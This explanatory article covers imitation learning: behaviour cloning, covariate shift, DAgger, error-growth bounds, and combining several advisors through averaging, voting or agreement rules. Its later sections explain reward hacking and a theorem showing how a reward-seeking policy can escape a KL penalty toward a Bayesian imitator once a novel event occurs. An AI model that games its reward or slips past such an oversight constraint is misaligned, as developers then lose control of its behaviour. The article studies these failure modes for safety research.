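# How imitation learners behave in new situations, and whether consulting many advisors limits the damage from a bad one

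## Imitation, new situations and ways of combining advisors

Imitation learning trains a machine by example. A person or an existing program, called the demonstrator, carries out a task while a computer records each situation and the action that followed. A learning algorithm then fits a model, called the imitator, that picks similar actions in similar situations. Engineers have used this method to build controllers for cars, drones and robot arms. A language model that learns to continue human-written text is also an imitator, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action.

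Imitation learning is weakest in situations that the recorded demonstrations don't cover. The imitator still outputs an action, but its training doesn't guarantee that the demonstrator would have chosen the same one. One proposed safeguard is to consult several models and act only when they agree.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the whole recipe in a few lines: collect demonstrations, choose a type of model, choose a measure of error, and adjust the model until the error is small. The product is a policy, a rule that assigns to each situation an action or a probability for every possible action. In symbols, close to those that Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, use, the learner picks

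$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \ \text{average over } (s,a) \in D \text{ of } \ell(\pi(s), a)$$

where D is the set of recorded pairs of situation s and action a, Π is the set of policies that the model can represent, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. For policies that output probabilities, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's actual action. A policy that gave that action 0.9 pays about 0.1, and a policy that gave it 0.01 pays about 4.6.

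The formula includes neither a goal nor consequences. It averages only over recorded situations, so an imitator can score perfectly no matter how it would behave in other situations.

### A van that never left the middle of the road

The standard example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN* (1988) that he trained the first version on 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the road's centre. It did not learn from a human driver, although later accounts often blur this. The network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Pomerleau hoped to train next on real images while a person drove, but he recognised that the network would need examples of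 recovery after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

He met the problem in practice in the next version. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes how a person drove the van for about five minutes while the computer paired each camera image, 30 by 32 pixels, with the driver's current steering direction. The driver kept to the middle of the road, as good drivers do. So the recordings contained no image of the road from a van that had strayed, and no example of steering back. (They also contained far too many images of straight road, and a long run of those could make the network unlearn its curves and steer straight ahead everywhere.)

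Pomerleau filled in the missing data with software that made 14 more images from every camera image, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction for each. Trained this way, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road where nobody had recorded data.

The trick worked because Pomerleau could use geometry to calculate what a driver would do if the van were a metre too far to the left. Most tasks have no such formula. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients, where nobody can restart a real relationship after a blunder and no simulation covers everything that clients might want. Even for the van, the copies covered shifts of only up to 1.75 metres to either side.

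### Two sources of novelty

An imitator can end up in an unfamiliar situation because of its own actions or because of outside events. Outside events are responsible if the demonstrator would also have met the situation had it been acting the whole time.

An imitator's own mistakes can carry it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. If a van steered by an imitator drifts to the left, its next camera image is taken from farther left, whereas a program that labels photographs can mislabel one without changing the next. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how these errors compound. Unfamiliar states make the policy less accurate, and its mistakes then lead to even less familiar states. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot hand, where one slightly misaligned grasp can start the same process. This is called covariate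 shift, a form of distribution shift (any difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use). In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length.

Spencer and colleagues show how ordinary testing can miss this. A human driver who is braking now was nearly always braking a moment ago, so an imitator that receives its own previous action as an input can predict the driver's next action very well by repeating the last one. Its error will be low on held-out recordings (demonstrations kept out of training), because the previous action in those recordings is always the human's. On the road, the previous action is the imitator's own. If it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes the input for its next prediction, and the car keeps braking. Language models have the same loop, since each word a model writes becomes part of its next input. *Inverse Reinforcement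 Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey of how developers refine such models, describes the same tendency of one mistake to lead to more.

In the other case, the demonstrator would have met the new situation too. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Pomerleau's Humvee was driving itself well in 1991 until it approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. No earlier error had led the vehicle to the bridge. Long laboratory testing showed that the network's steering depended on the grass along the roadside, which the bridge lacked. An ALVINN network trained on gently curved artificial roads similarly failed at a sharp bend, and at a fork the 1988 network could output two widely different directions and oscillate between them. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a car trained only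 on dry, sunny roads that then meets a blizzard.

The two sources of novelty need different remedies. When the imitator's own mistakes lead it into new situations, engineers can run it, see where it strays, and ask the demonstrator what to do in those places. This takes the demonstrator's time, but it works because the problem appears in testing. Engineers can't test the imitator on something nobody thought of, such as an unfamiliar bridge. The two sources can also combine. A car that skids because of new ice soon finds itself at angles to the road that no careful driver ever recorded.

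### Why a match on familiar inputs leaves the rest open

The steering rules "keep parallel to the grass" and "keep between the edges of the asphalt" could well have given the same answer on every road where Pomerleau recorded his driving. If so, behaviour cloning would assign them the same error, and recording more driving on the same kind of road would not separate them. At the bridge, however, they give different answers. Which rule the network learns depends on factors unrelated to the demonstrator, such as the network's design and the random numbers that set its starting weights.

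Goel and colleagues point out that if the demonstrator meets none of the same situations in the new environment as in the old one, even unlimited recordings from the old environment cannot determine what the demonstrator would do in the new one.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much models trained on the same data can differ in new situations. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on one data set of sentence pairs to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. On new pairs of the familiar kind, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object (if the doctor visited the lawyer, it does not follow that the lawyer visited the doctor), accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and a copy's score on the familiar pairs did not indicate how well it would do.

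Those models are old and small. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied newer models that are still tiny by current standards, with 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). They compared copies that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. Every copy got steadily better at predicting text. The copies came to agree on frequent words, but on rare words they finished further apart than before training. The larger models drew back together faster late in training, so scale may narrow the spread. These results measure only how well the copies agree with each other, not how well they agree with the demonstrator.

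Spencer and colleagues, however, found that plain behaviour cloning does excellently on the benchmarks researchers commonly used to study imitation, and they argue that those benchmarks are too easy to show the problem. Their theory agrees with that of Goel and colleagues when the conditions are compared. Cloning recovers the demonstrator's policy when the model can represent it and the data cover every situation that matters, a condition that a bridge on a route of grassy roads breaks.

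### Three kinds of "many advisors"

An advisor is any model or person whose recommendation is one input to a decision. If an imitator's behaviour on a new input depends partly on accidents of training, consulting several is a natural idea, but "many advisors" can refer to quite different arrangements.

The advisors can be several hypotheses about one demonstrator. A single learner keeps a list of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted the demonstrator's actions well. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with about half a million candidate descriptions of how a travel agent chooses restaurants for her clients. In Pomerleau's driving example, the list would include both the grass rule and the asphalt rule, and both would fit the training data. The approach is attractive because of an assumption called realizability, that the true demonstrator is on the list. If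 so, at least one advisor is right in every situation, however strange. Goel and colleagues use this by running one policy that fits the recordings and stopping as soon as any of a small set of rival policies that fit equally well would act differently.

Consulting many advisors can also mean using an ensemble, which is a group of models trained on the same data for the same task. The 100 copies of BERT would make one. Engineers can produce an ensemble easily by repeating the training with different random numbers, but nothing guarantees that any member is right. Even the best of the 100 copies got a third of the answers wrong on the swapped sentences. Every member also lacks whatever the data lack. For example, every network in an ensemble trained on driving data from grassy roads might depend on the grass.

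Finally, different teams can build the advisors separately, using different data and methods. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) studies this arrangement for models that generate text, code or images. It assumes only that some number of the models are safe, without knowing which. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends largely on how independently the teams worked. However, even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same output, and requiring them to agree then often produces no answer.

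### From several recommendations to one action

A combination rule turns the advisors' recommendations into a single action. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes a rule, running by 1992, that selects one advisor to follow. Pomerleau trained one network on one-lane roads and another on two-lane roads, and trained each to reconstruct its input image as well as steer. A poor reconstruction indicated that the road was unfamiliar to that network. Along a quarter-mile test stretch, reconstruction error and steering error had a correlation of 0.92. The system let the network with the best reconstruction steer, and treated poor reconstructions from all the networks as a warning that none was reliable on that road. This kind of selection needs a reliable measure of how familiar the situation is to each advisor. Pomerleau credited his measure's success to using very small networks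 with narrow training.

Other rules work from the recommendations alone. Suppose a car has three possible actions and two models of how its demonstrator would drive. Model A gives the actions probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and Model B gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

| | Hold the lane | Slow down | Swerve | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
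| Average | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Averaging gives the swerve a probability of 0.2, even though Model A rules it out completely. If the same situation came up ten times, the car would have about an 89% chance of swerving at least once. Adding more advisors reduces a bad one's influence but doesn't remove it. If one of ten advisors gives a disastrous action a probability of 1, the average still gives that action a probability of at least 0.1 every time.

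If each model votes for its favourite action, "hold the lane" wins by two votes to none. This removes the swerve, but the result doesn't show that the models disagreed about it. Voting fails when most of the advisors favour the same bad action.

The strict option is to take the minimum, which gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it, so the swerve gets 0. The three minimums add up to 0.6, and Cohen and colleagues use the missing 0.4 as the probability of a query, a request that the demonstrator choose the action. With two models, this leftover equals the amount by which they disagree, so identical models never trigger a query and models that give probability to none of the same actions always do. Cohen and colleagues take the minimum only over models that have predicted the demonstrator well enough so far, because otherwise one absurd model could block every action.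 An agreement rule is a rule that gives an action no more probability than its least favourable trusted advisors do.

The leftover probability can also go to abstaining, which means returning no answer. Kalai and colleagues allow several attempts before abstaining. In the strictest useful setting of their method, each attempt in this example would fail with probability 0.4, so three attempts would all fail about 6% of the time. The probability of swerving would stay at 0 on every attempt.

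This caution can also suppress useful actions. Suppose that model B is accurate because a child has run into the road and the demonstrator really would swerve four times in ten. Under the minimum rule, the car never swerves without querying. It queries with probability 0.4, and the demonstrator then swerves with probability 0.4, so the overall probability of swerving is only 0.16. A car with no demonstrator at hand needs a safe action to take while it waits, and there may not be one on a motorway.

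The example also favors the minimum rule, because model A happened to be right about the swerve. If A had also given the swerve 0.4, the minimum would have been 0.4 and the two models would have agreed, so there would have been no query. The case for consulting many advisors therefore depends on how badly one imitator can fail in a new situation, and on whether the others fail with it.

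## Theory: how far one imitator's errors can grow

Theorists have worked out how large an imitator's total error can grow as its mistakes compound, given how often it makes mistakes on the demonstrator's recordings. The answer depends on the length of the task, whether the actions are discrete or continuous, and whether any model the learner can represent matches the demonstrator's behavior.

### How one mistake can cost a whole run

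*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the error of plain behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), so the total penalty for a run is at most T. Let e_t be the probability that, at step t of a run by the demonstrator, the imitator would have chosen a different action, and let ε be the average of e_t over all T steps.

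The argument follows a run up to the imitator's first mistake. (It is simplest for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation.) Until that mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in one of the demonstrator's situations. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e_t. After it there is no guarantee at all, and each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps, counting the mistake itself, may cost 1. Adding this up gives

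$$\text{extra cost} \ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \ =\ T^2\varepsilon$$

With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, T²ε is 1. If each mistake affected only its own step, the total would be Tε, or 0.01. For a task of 1,000 steps with the same ε, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 0.1.

The timing of the mistakes matters too. If they are equally likely at every step, the middle expression comes to about 0.5. It reaches the full 1 only if all the risk is in the first step. The imitator then has a 1% chance of a wrong first action, which averages to 0.0001 over the hundred steps, and that one mistake ruins all hundred. In this case, an expected cost of 1 means that 99 runs out of 100 are perfect and one is a complete failure. At ε = 0.01 the bound equals 100, the cost of failing at every step, so a 1% error rate on recordings guarantees nothing about a task this long.

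*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems where error does grow this fast. In one, credited to Kääriäinen, a learner predicts a sequence and receives its own previous output as input. With the numbers above, it makes about 0.5 mistakes per run, compared with 0.01 if it received the correct previous output each time.

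### DAgger: labels for the imitator's own situations

The square comes from measuring errors in the demonstrator's situations and then running the imitator in different ones. If ε were instead the imitator's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself, a better bound would hold. Ross and colleagues prove it by comparing a series of mixed runs. In the first, the demonstrator takes all T steps. In the next, the imitator takes one step and hands over to the demonstrator, then it takes two steps, and so on until it takes them all. Neighbouring runs differ in a single action. If the imitator picks the demonstrator's action there, the cost doesn't change. If it picks another, the cost rises by at most some amount u, the most that one wrong action can add when the demonstrator takes over right afterwards. Summing the T differences gives

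$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ \le\ J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected cost of a run, π̂ is the imitator and π* is the demonstrator.

The value of u depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected. A driver who takes over a van that has drifted half a metre can steer it back in a few steps, so u is a small number such as 3, and the bound in the example is 0.03. If the van has just gone off a cliff, the driver can do nothing, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. If the only cost is disagreement with the demonstrator, u is at most 1, and the bound is Tε.

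To get a low error rate in its own situations, an imitator needs training data from them. Ross and colleagues collect it with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains a first imitator on the recordings. This is ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. The imitator performs the task while a computer records every situation that it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
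3. The demonstrator labels each of these situations with the action that he or she would have taken there. The labels don't alter the run, which may already have ended in a ditch.
4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new imitator on the whole collection and returns to step 2. After a set number of rounds it keeps the imitator that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also take over from the imitator at randomly chosen steps. The first imitators are often so poor that, without this help, they would fill the training data with situations a better imitator would never meet.

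The proof treats each round as a test on the new situations that the current imitator reached. A "no-regret" learning method has an average error, over many tests, that approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Suppose some policy in the class would have done well on all the collected situations together. Then the imitators did nearly as well on average, each in its own situations, and at least one of them did no worse than that average. The uTε bound applies to that imitator, with an added term that shrinks as the rounds continue. In the example, that term could easily be larger than 0.01, so the learner would need many rounds to get the full benefit.

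The guarantee therefore depends on several assumptions. The training method must have the no-regret property, which Ross and colleagues ensure by using a strongly convex loss (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point). Linear controllers can meet this condition, but deep neural networks generally don't. Some policy in the class must fit the demonstrator's labels in all the collected situations. The demonstrator must be able to say what they would do in situations that someone else got into. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. Every round must also begin with a fresh start, and early imitators must be free to fail. Cohen and colleagues note that all earlier formal work on imitation also assumes such restarts, and they drop this assumption to cover environments that never restart.

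Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A linear controller learned to copy a person's steering from small images of the track. Plain behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off by the end of 15 rounds of one lap each.

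In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because no recording contained that situation. DAgger's best version travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300. On handwriting recognition, where only the previous letter feeds back into the next prediction, DAgger raised accuracy only slightly, from 83.6% to 85.5%.

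Later versions of DAgger use an ensemble to decide when to hand control to the demonstrator.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For over a decade, many researchers saw the gap between T² and T as the main theoretical reason to prefer interaction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that most of this gap disappears under common conditions. Their analysis counts whole runs instead of steps.

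Let p be the probability that a run contains at least one disagreement between imitator and demonstrator. A run without disagreements has the same result as if the demonstrator had acted, so the expected loss from imitation is at most p times R, where R is the largest total that a run can gain or lose. The imitator and demonstrator face the same situations until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever of them is acting, and we can estimate it from the demonstrator's recordings alone. If a candidate policy disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere in 1% of runs, then 1,000 recorded runs will almost certainly include a disagreement, whether each run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

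For a demonstrator who doesn't act at random, Foster and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic penalty satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \ \le\ 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here J is the expected reward, n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and 95% confidence, the loss is at most 1.4% of R. If the task gives a single reward at the end, R is fixed and the bound doesn't depend on T. If every step can gain or lose up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger when u is small.

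The T²ε bound is still correct. It limits how badly an imitator with a given ε can perform, whereas Foster and colleagues bound how badly an imitator trained on n recorded runs can perform. They show that the two worst cases behind the older estimate don't occur together. The most damaging mistakes are concentrated at the start of a run, so their average over T steps is very small, and ε must therefore be lower for long tasks with the same number of recordings.

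The conditions are realizability (the demonstrator is among the candidates) and parameter sharing (one set of weights picks the action at every step, as in a language model). If the learner had to fit a separate policy for each step, log |Π| would grow with T, and with a reward at every step the error would again grow with T². A demonstrator who acts with some randomness is also harder to imitate. The error then shrinks only as 1/√n, and when every step carries a reward, the number of recordings needed grows with T² in the worst case, even if the learner can interact with the demonstrator.

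In experiments, Foster and colleagues lengthened two tasks, one with a simulated walking figure and one with the Atari game Beamrider, from 50 to 500 steps. The imitator's shortfall, as a share of the demonstrator's reward, stayed level or fell. They gave each imitator the same network design as its demonstrator, which guaranteed realizability. But the shortfall grew with length when a small language model had to learn to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the more complex policy that longer bracket sequences need.

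Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can beat behaviour cloning on every class of policies under these conditions, though one can on particular classes. In one of their constructions, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but a simple second action repairs any first action. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair. They think that interaction does help in practice, and that the usual assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

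### Steering angles are harder to copy than words

The argument about whole runs needs the imitator to match the demonstrator exactly on most of them. A language model can do that because it picks each word from a finite list. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so an imitator that is off by a thousandth of a degree has not matched. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which n examples bring the imitator's action within about 1/n of the demonstrator's, yet the probability of a mismatch stays at 1. Both p and ε are then 1, and neither bound is informative. The imitator's performance in such cases depends on whether small inaccuracies stay small.

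An imitator's errors can grow exponentially because it doesn't know how its actions will move the system. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x, the distance from the correct path. At each step x becomes either ρx + a or −ρx + a, where a is the imitator's action and ρ is a known number above 1. The imitator doesn't know which formula applies, and a demonstrator who is always exactly on the path never reveals it. Close to the path, a smooth imitator acts roughly as a = kx for some k, so each step multiplies x by about ρ + k under one formula and −ρ + k under the other. Whatever k is, one of these factors is at least ρ in size, and under that formula the error grows exponentially.

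This toy system is unstable, since x would grow even if the imitator did nothing. The main theorem covers stable systems, in which the effect of a small push dies away. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a pair of such systems, each with its own demonstrator, whose recordings look the same. Each demonstrator's way of acting would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. The theorem applies to smooth imitators that react only to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. In whichever system such an imitator does worse, its error when acting is at least about 1.05^T times the error achievable on the demonstrator's recordings, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

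When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a cloned policy on this construction, its error on held-out recordings fell while its performance in use got worse. Purely random actions did better than every trained policy they tested.

More complicated imitators did better than plain cloning. Action chunking, where the imitator picks several actions at once and carries them out without checking the system's state in between, avoided exponential error growth in the test because the system settles by itself during each chunk. If the system can be unstable without the demonstrator's corrections, no imitator design is enough, because for some such systems the error of any method that learns only from recordings grows as 2^T, again up to a ceiling and a constant. An error of 0.0001 that doubles at each step passes 1 after 14 steps.

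These are worst cases, so they don't contradict Foster and colleagues' result with the walking figure, whose joint controls are also continuous. Good data can also rule them out. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with plain behaviour cloning, errors grow at most in proportion to T if the demonstrator can steady the system and the demonstrator's states are spread smoothly in every direction, for example by random disturbances. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose.

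### When no available model fits the demonstrator

Realizability often fails in practice. The planning program that played Super Mario Bros. had access to the game's complete internal state and could simulate the future exactly, whereas the imitator was a set of linear classifiers using screen features. Very probably, no setting of those classifiers could reproduce the planner. This may partly explain why DAgger helped so much there, even though Foster and colleagues prove that interaction has no general advantage in the realizable case.

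If even the best candidate mismatches the demonstrator at an average rate of ε, cloning that scores candidates only by counting mismatches can lose RTε, no matter how many recordings it has. With R = T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, this loss is 1, the same as in the classical bound. Foster and colleagues can remove the extra factor of T only by assuming a closer fit between the best candidate and the demonstrator over whole runs.

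*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies this problem for imitators and for language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, the ratio of the trained model's error to that of the best model in the class grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The paper concludes that there is little hope of doing much better with an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. On a text of 100 tokens, for example, training could return a model with an error of around 0.1 when the best available model had an error of 0.001. The paper leaves open whether access to the demonstrator would get around this limit. It also questions whether additive misspecification, a standard measure of misfit, is meaningful for training language models on large amounts of text.

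This doesn't conflict with the horizon-free bound of Foster and colleagues, because in their setting the best candidate's error is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by T.

### When more recordings are enough

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. An engineer with a failing imitator can use these regimes to help decide whether to record more demonstrations or bring the demonstrator back to label the imitator's mistakes.

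In the easy regime, the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and needs only more recordings to improve. As it gets them, its errors shrink everywhere the demonstrator goes, so it strays less and less.

In the middle regime, which Spencer and colleagues call "Goldilocks", no candidate fits perfectly, but the demonstrator has visited every kind of situation that the imitator gets into, if only rarely. Suppose 1% of the recorded images show the van near the edge of the road, but the imitator spends 10% of its time there. Plain cloning gives those images too little weight. An engineer who can run the imitator, for instance in a simulator, can measure this ratio of 10 and weight the images accordingly, with no new labels from the demonstrator. The methods of Spencer and colleagues require that this ratio have an upper limit and that the demonstrator be able to recover from a single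 wrong action almost at once. They admit that the second requirement is often very strong.

In the hard regime, the imitator reaches situations that the demonstrator never visited. The ratio is then infinite, and weighting the demonstrations differently can't supply the missing examples. In the case of the Mario stuck against an obstacle, another thousand games by the same planner would contain no example of getting free, because the planner never got stuck. Someone has to either label the situations the imitator reaches, as in DAgger, or make the demonstrator start from bad positions.

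### The same environment in training and in use

All these bounds compare the imitator with the demonstrator in the training environment. In the theorems of Foster and colleagues, both act under the same rules and the same probabilities of events. Simchowitz and colleagues also have the imitator act in the system that produced the recordings. DAgger collects labels only for situations that arise while it is running.

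Suppose that one recorded image in 10,000 shows a bridge, and that the imitator is always wrong on bridges and otherwise perfect. Its ε is then 0.0001, so its extra cost on a 100-step drive through the same region is at most T²ε = 1. In a city where one image in 50 shows a bridge, the same imitator has an ε of 0.02, and T²ε is 200. Even the worst possible drive has a cost of only 100, so the bound is useless there.

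If the recordings contain no bridges, the measured error may be zero. DAgger doesn't help unless somebody takes the van to a bridge during training. Realizability isn't enough either, because behaviour cloning could still return the grass rule even when the asphalt rule is among the candidates.

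## Theory: averaging over models of the demonstrator in a new situation

A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its candidate models, weighting each model by its past success. It therefore doesn't have to choose between the grass rule and the asphalt rule, and the asphalt rule would still affect its predictions at the bridge. But averaging also leaves a little probability on many actions that the demonstrator would never take. These small probabilities matter little while the imitator simply acts, but much more when developers use it to restrain a system that pursues a reward.

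### How a Bayesian imitator learns

Before seeing any data, the learner gives each model ν of the demonstrator a weight w(ν), called its prior, and the weights add up to 1. After each action by the demonstrator, the learner multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model had given to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The result is the posterior. The imitator's own prediction, ξ, is the average

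$$\xi(a \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(a \mid h)$$

where h is the history so far and a is the next action.

Suppose two models of a driver start with equal weights. The driver slows down at a junction, an action that had probability 0.9 under the first model and 0.3 under the second. The weights become 0.75 and 0.25. After two more observations like this one, they are about 0.96 and 0.04. If the two models had assigned the same probability to everything the driver did, the weights would stay equal however many junctions we observed.

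In the most general version, Solomonoff induction, the list contains every computer program that outputs such predictions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Realizability then requires only that some program could compute the demonstrator's behaviour. The exact average is not computable, so nobody can run this learner, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

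### KL divergence and the pursuit of reward

Developers of language models often start from an imitator and continue with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more probable if they earn a high score, called the reward. The reward only approximates what the developers want, so the trained policy may find behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted. This is reward hacking. A common countermeasure is to penalise the policy for departing from the imitator, which in this role is called the base policy. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

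$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_{a} \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Here π is the trained policy, β is the base policy, and a can be a single action or a whole sequence of them. The divergence is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If π always carries out a plan that β would carry out once in 1,000 runs, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If π ever does something to which β gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

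As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each base probability by exp(R/λ), where R is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers. The base policy gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a faulty reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. Combining the formula with these numbers gives:

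| | Probability of the worst answer | Average true quality | KL from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.9 nats |
| Penalty weight 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 2.3 nats |
| No penalty | 1 | 0.40 | 3.9 nats |

A little optimisation improves answers on average because it mostly removes the mediocre one. With more optimisation, the policy mostly gives an answer that the base policy would give one time in fifty. The base policy is the same in every row.

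### A small alteration that past data cannot reveal

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell ask how well this penalty works when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator and something happens for the first time. Their Theorem 1 gives a pessimistic answer. Cohen and Hutter also wrote *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, with Nanda.

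The proof starts with any program that predicts the demonstrator, and adds an instruction to it. The altered program predicts exactly what the original does until some event E occurs, and then predicts that the demonstrator will do whatever earns the most reward. The instruction adds length Δ, which covers a description of the event, a description of the reward, a target score, and a fixed amount of code for planning. The prior depends only on a program's length, so the planning code can be short even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

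If E has never happened before, the original and altered programs assigned the same probability to every past action. Updating therefore multiplied both weights by the same numbers, so their ratio is still the prior ratio, 2^−Δ. The same alteration can be made to every program in the list, and the original weights add up to 1, so the altered programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.

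Take Δ = 20. A program of 1,000 bits becomes one of 1,020 bits and starts with 1/1,048,576 of the original's weight. A century of recordings without the event would leave that ratio exactly where it was. When the event comes, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−20 times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm in the KL divergence can then never exceed log 2^20, so

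$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \ \le\ \Delta \log 2$$

which is 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. The printed theorem divides by log 2 where this step multiplies. With logarithms to base 2 the difference vanishes, because log 2 is then 1. With natural logarithms, the printed formula gives 28.9, which is still a valid upper limit but about twice as large as it needs to be. The paper's experiments measure KL in nats, so 13.9 is the figure to compare with them.

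The reward-seeking policy uses up the 13.9 nats only once, however long it continues, because the imitator updates on the policy's actions as though the demonstrator had taken them. Suppose the altered programs predict each reward-seeking action with certainty and all the others give it a probability of 1 in 10. Each action then multiplies the odds in favour of the altered programs by ten. After six actions the odds are about even, and the policy has used up 13.1 of the 13.9 nats. From then on, the imitator gives reward-seeking actions increasing probability, and a penalty for departing from the imitator has almost no effect.

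Nobody knows a realistic value for Δ, but 20 bits is probably far too few for a planning program and a description of a reward. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch would require 693 nats. That is a lot for a single short reply, but over 10,000 actions it averages only 0.07 nats per action, so a limit of 0.1 nats per action would allow the whole switch. The theorem is therefore more worrying for systems that act for a long time than for those that answer one question.

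Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction instead of by ratio. It does worse because a limit of 0.01 lets a policy move 1% of its probability onto the most rewarding plan, even if the demonstrator would never carry out that plan and the imitator assigns it zero probability. They prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the reward gain probability.

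### Why more recordings help so slowly

More data makes some events familiar, and an event that has already happened can no longer trigger the alteration undetected. But Proposition 2 of the paper shows that simple new events run out very slowly. An event is simpler if a shorter program can describe it. For the simplest event that hasn't happened yet but eventually will, the length of the shortest such program rises over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit, even log(log t).

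The proof uses only the time step. Reaching step T is an event that has never happened before, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. After a trillion steps, for example, step 10^100 is still to come, and its description takes only a few characters. But the proposition doesn't specify when the next simple event will happen, and a policy that stops running next week will never reach step 10^100. Real environments also contain simple first occurrences unrelated to the time step, such as the bridge, but the proposition doesn't estimate how common they are.

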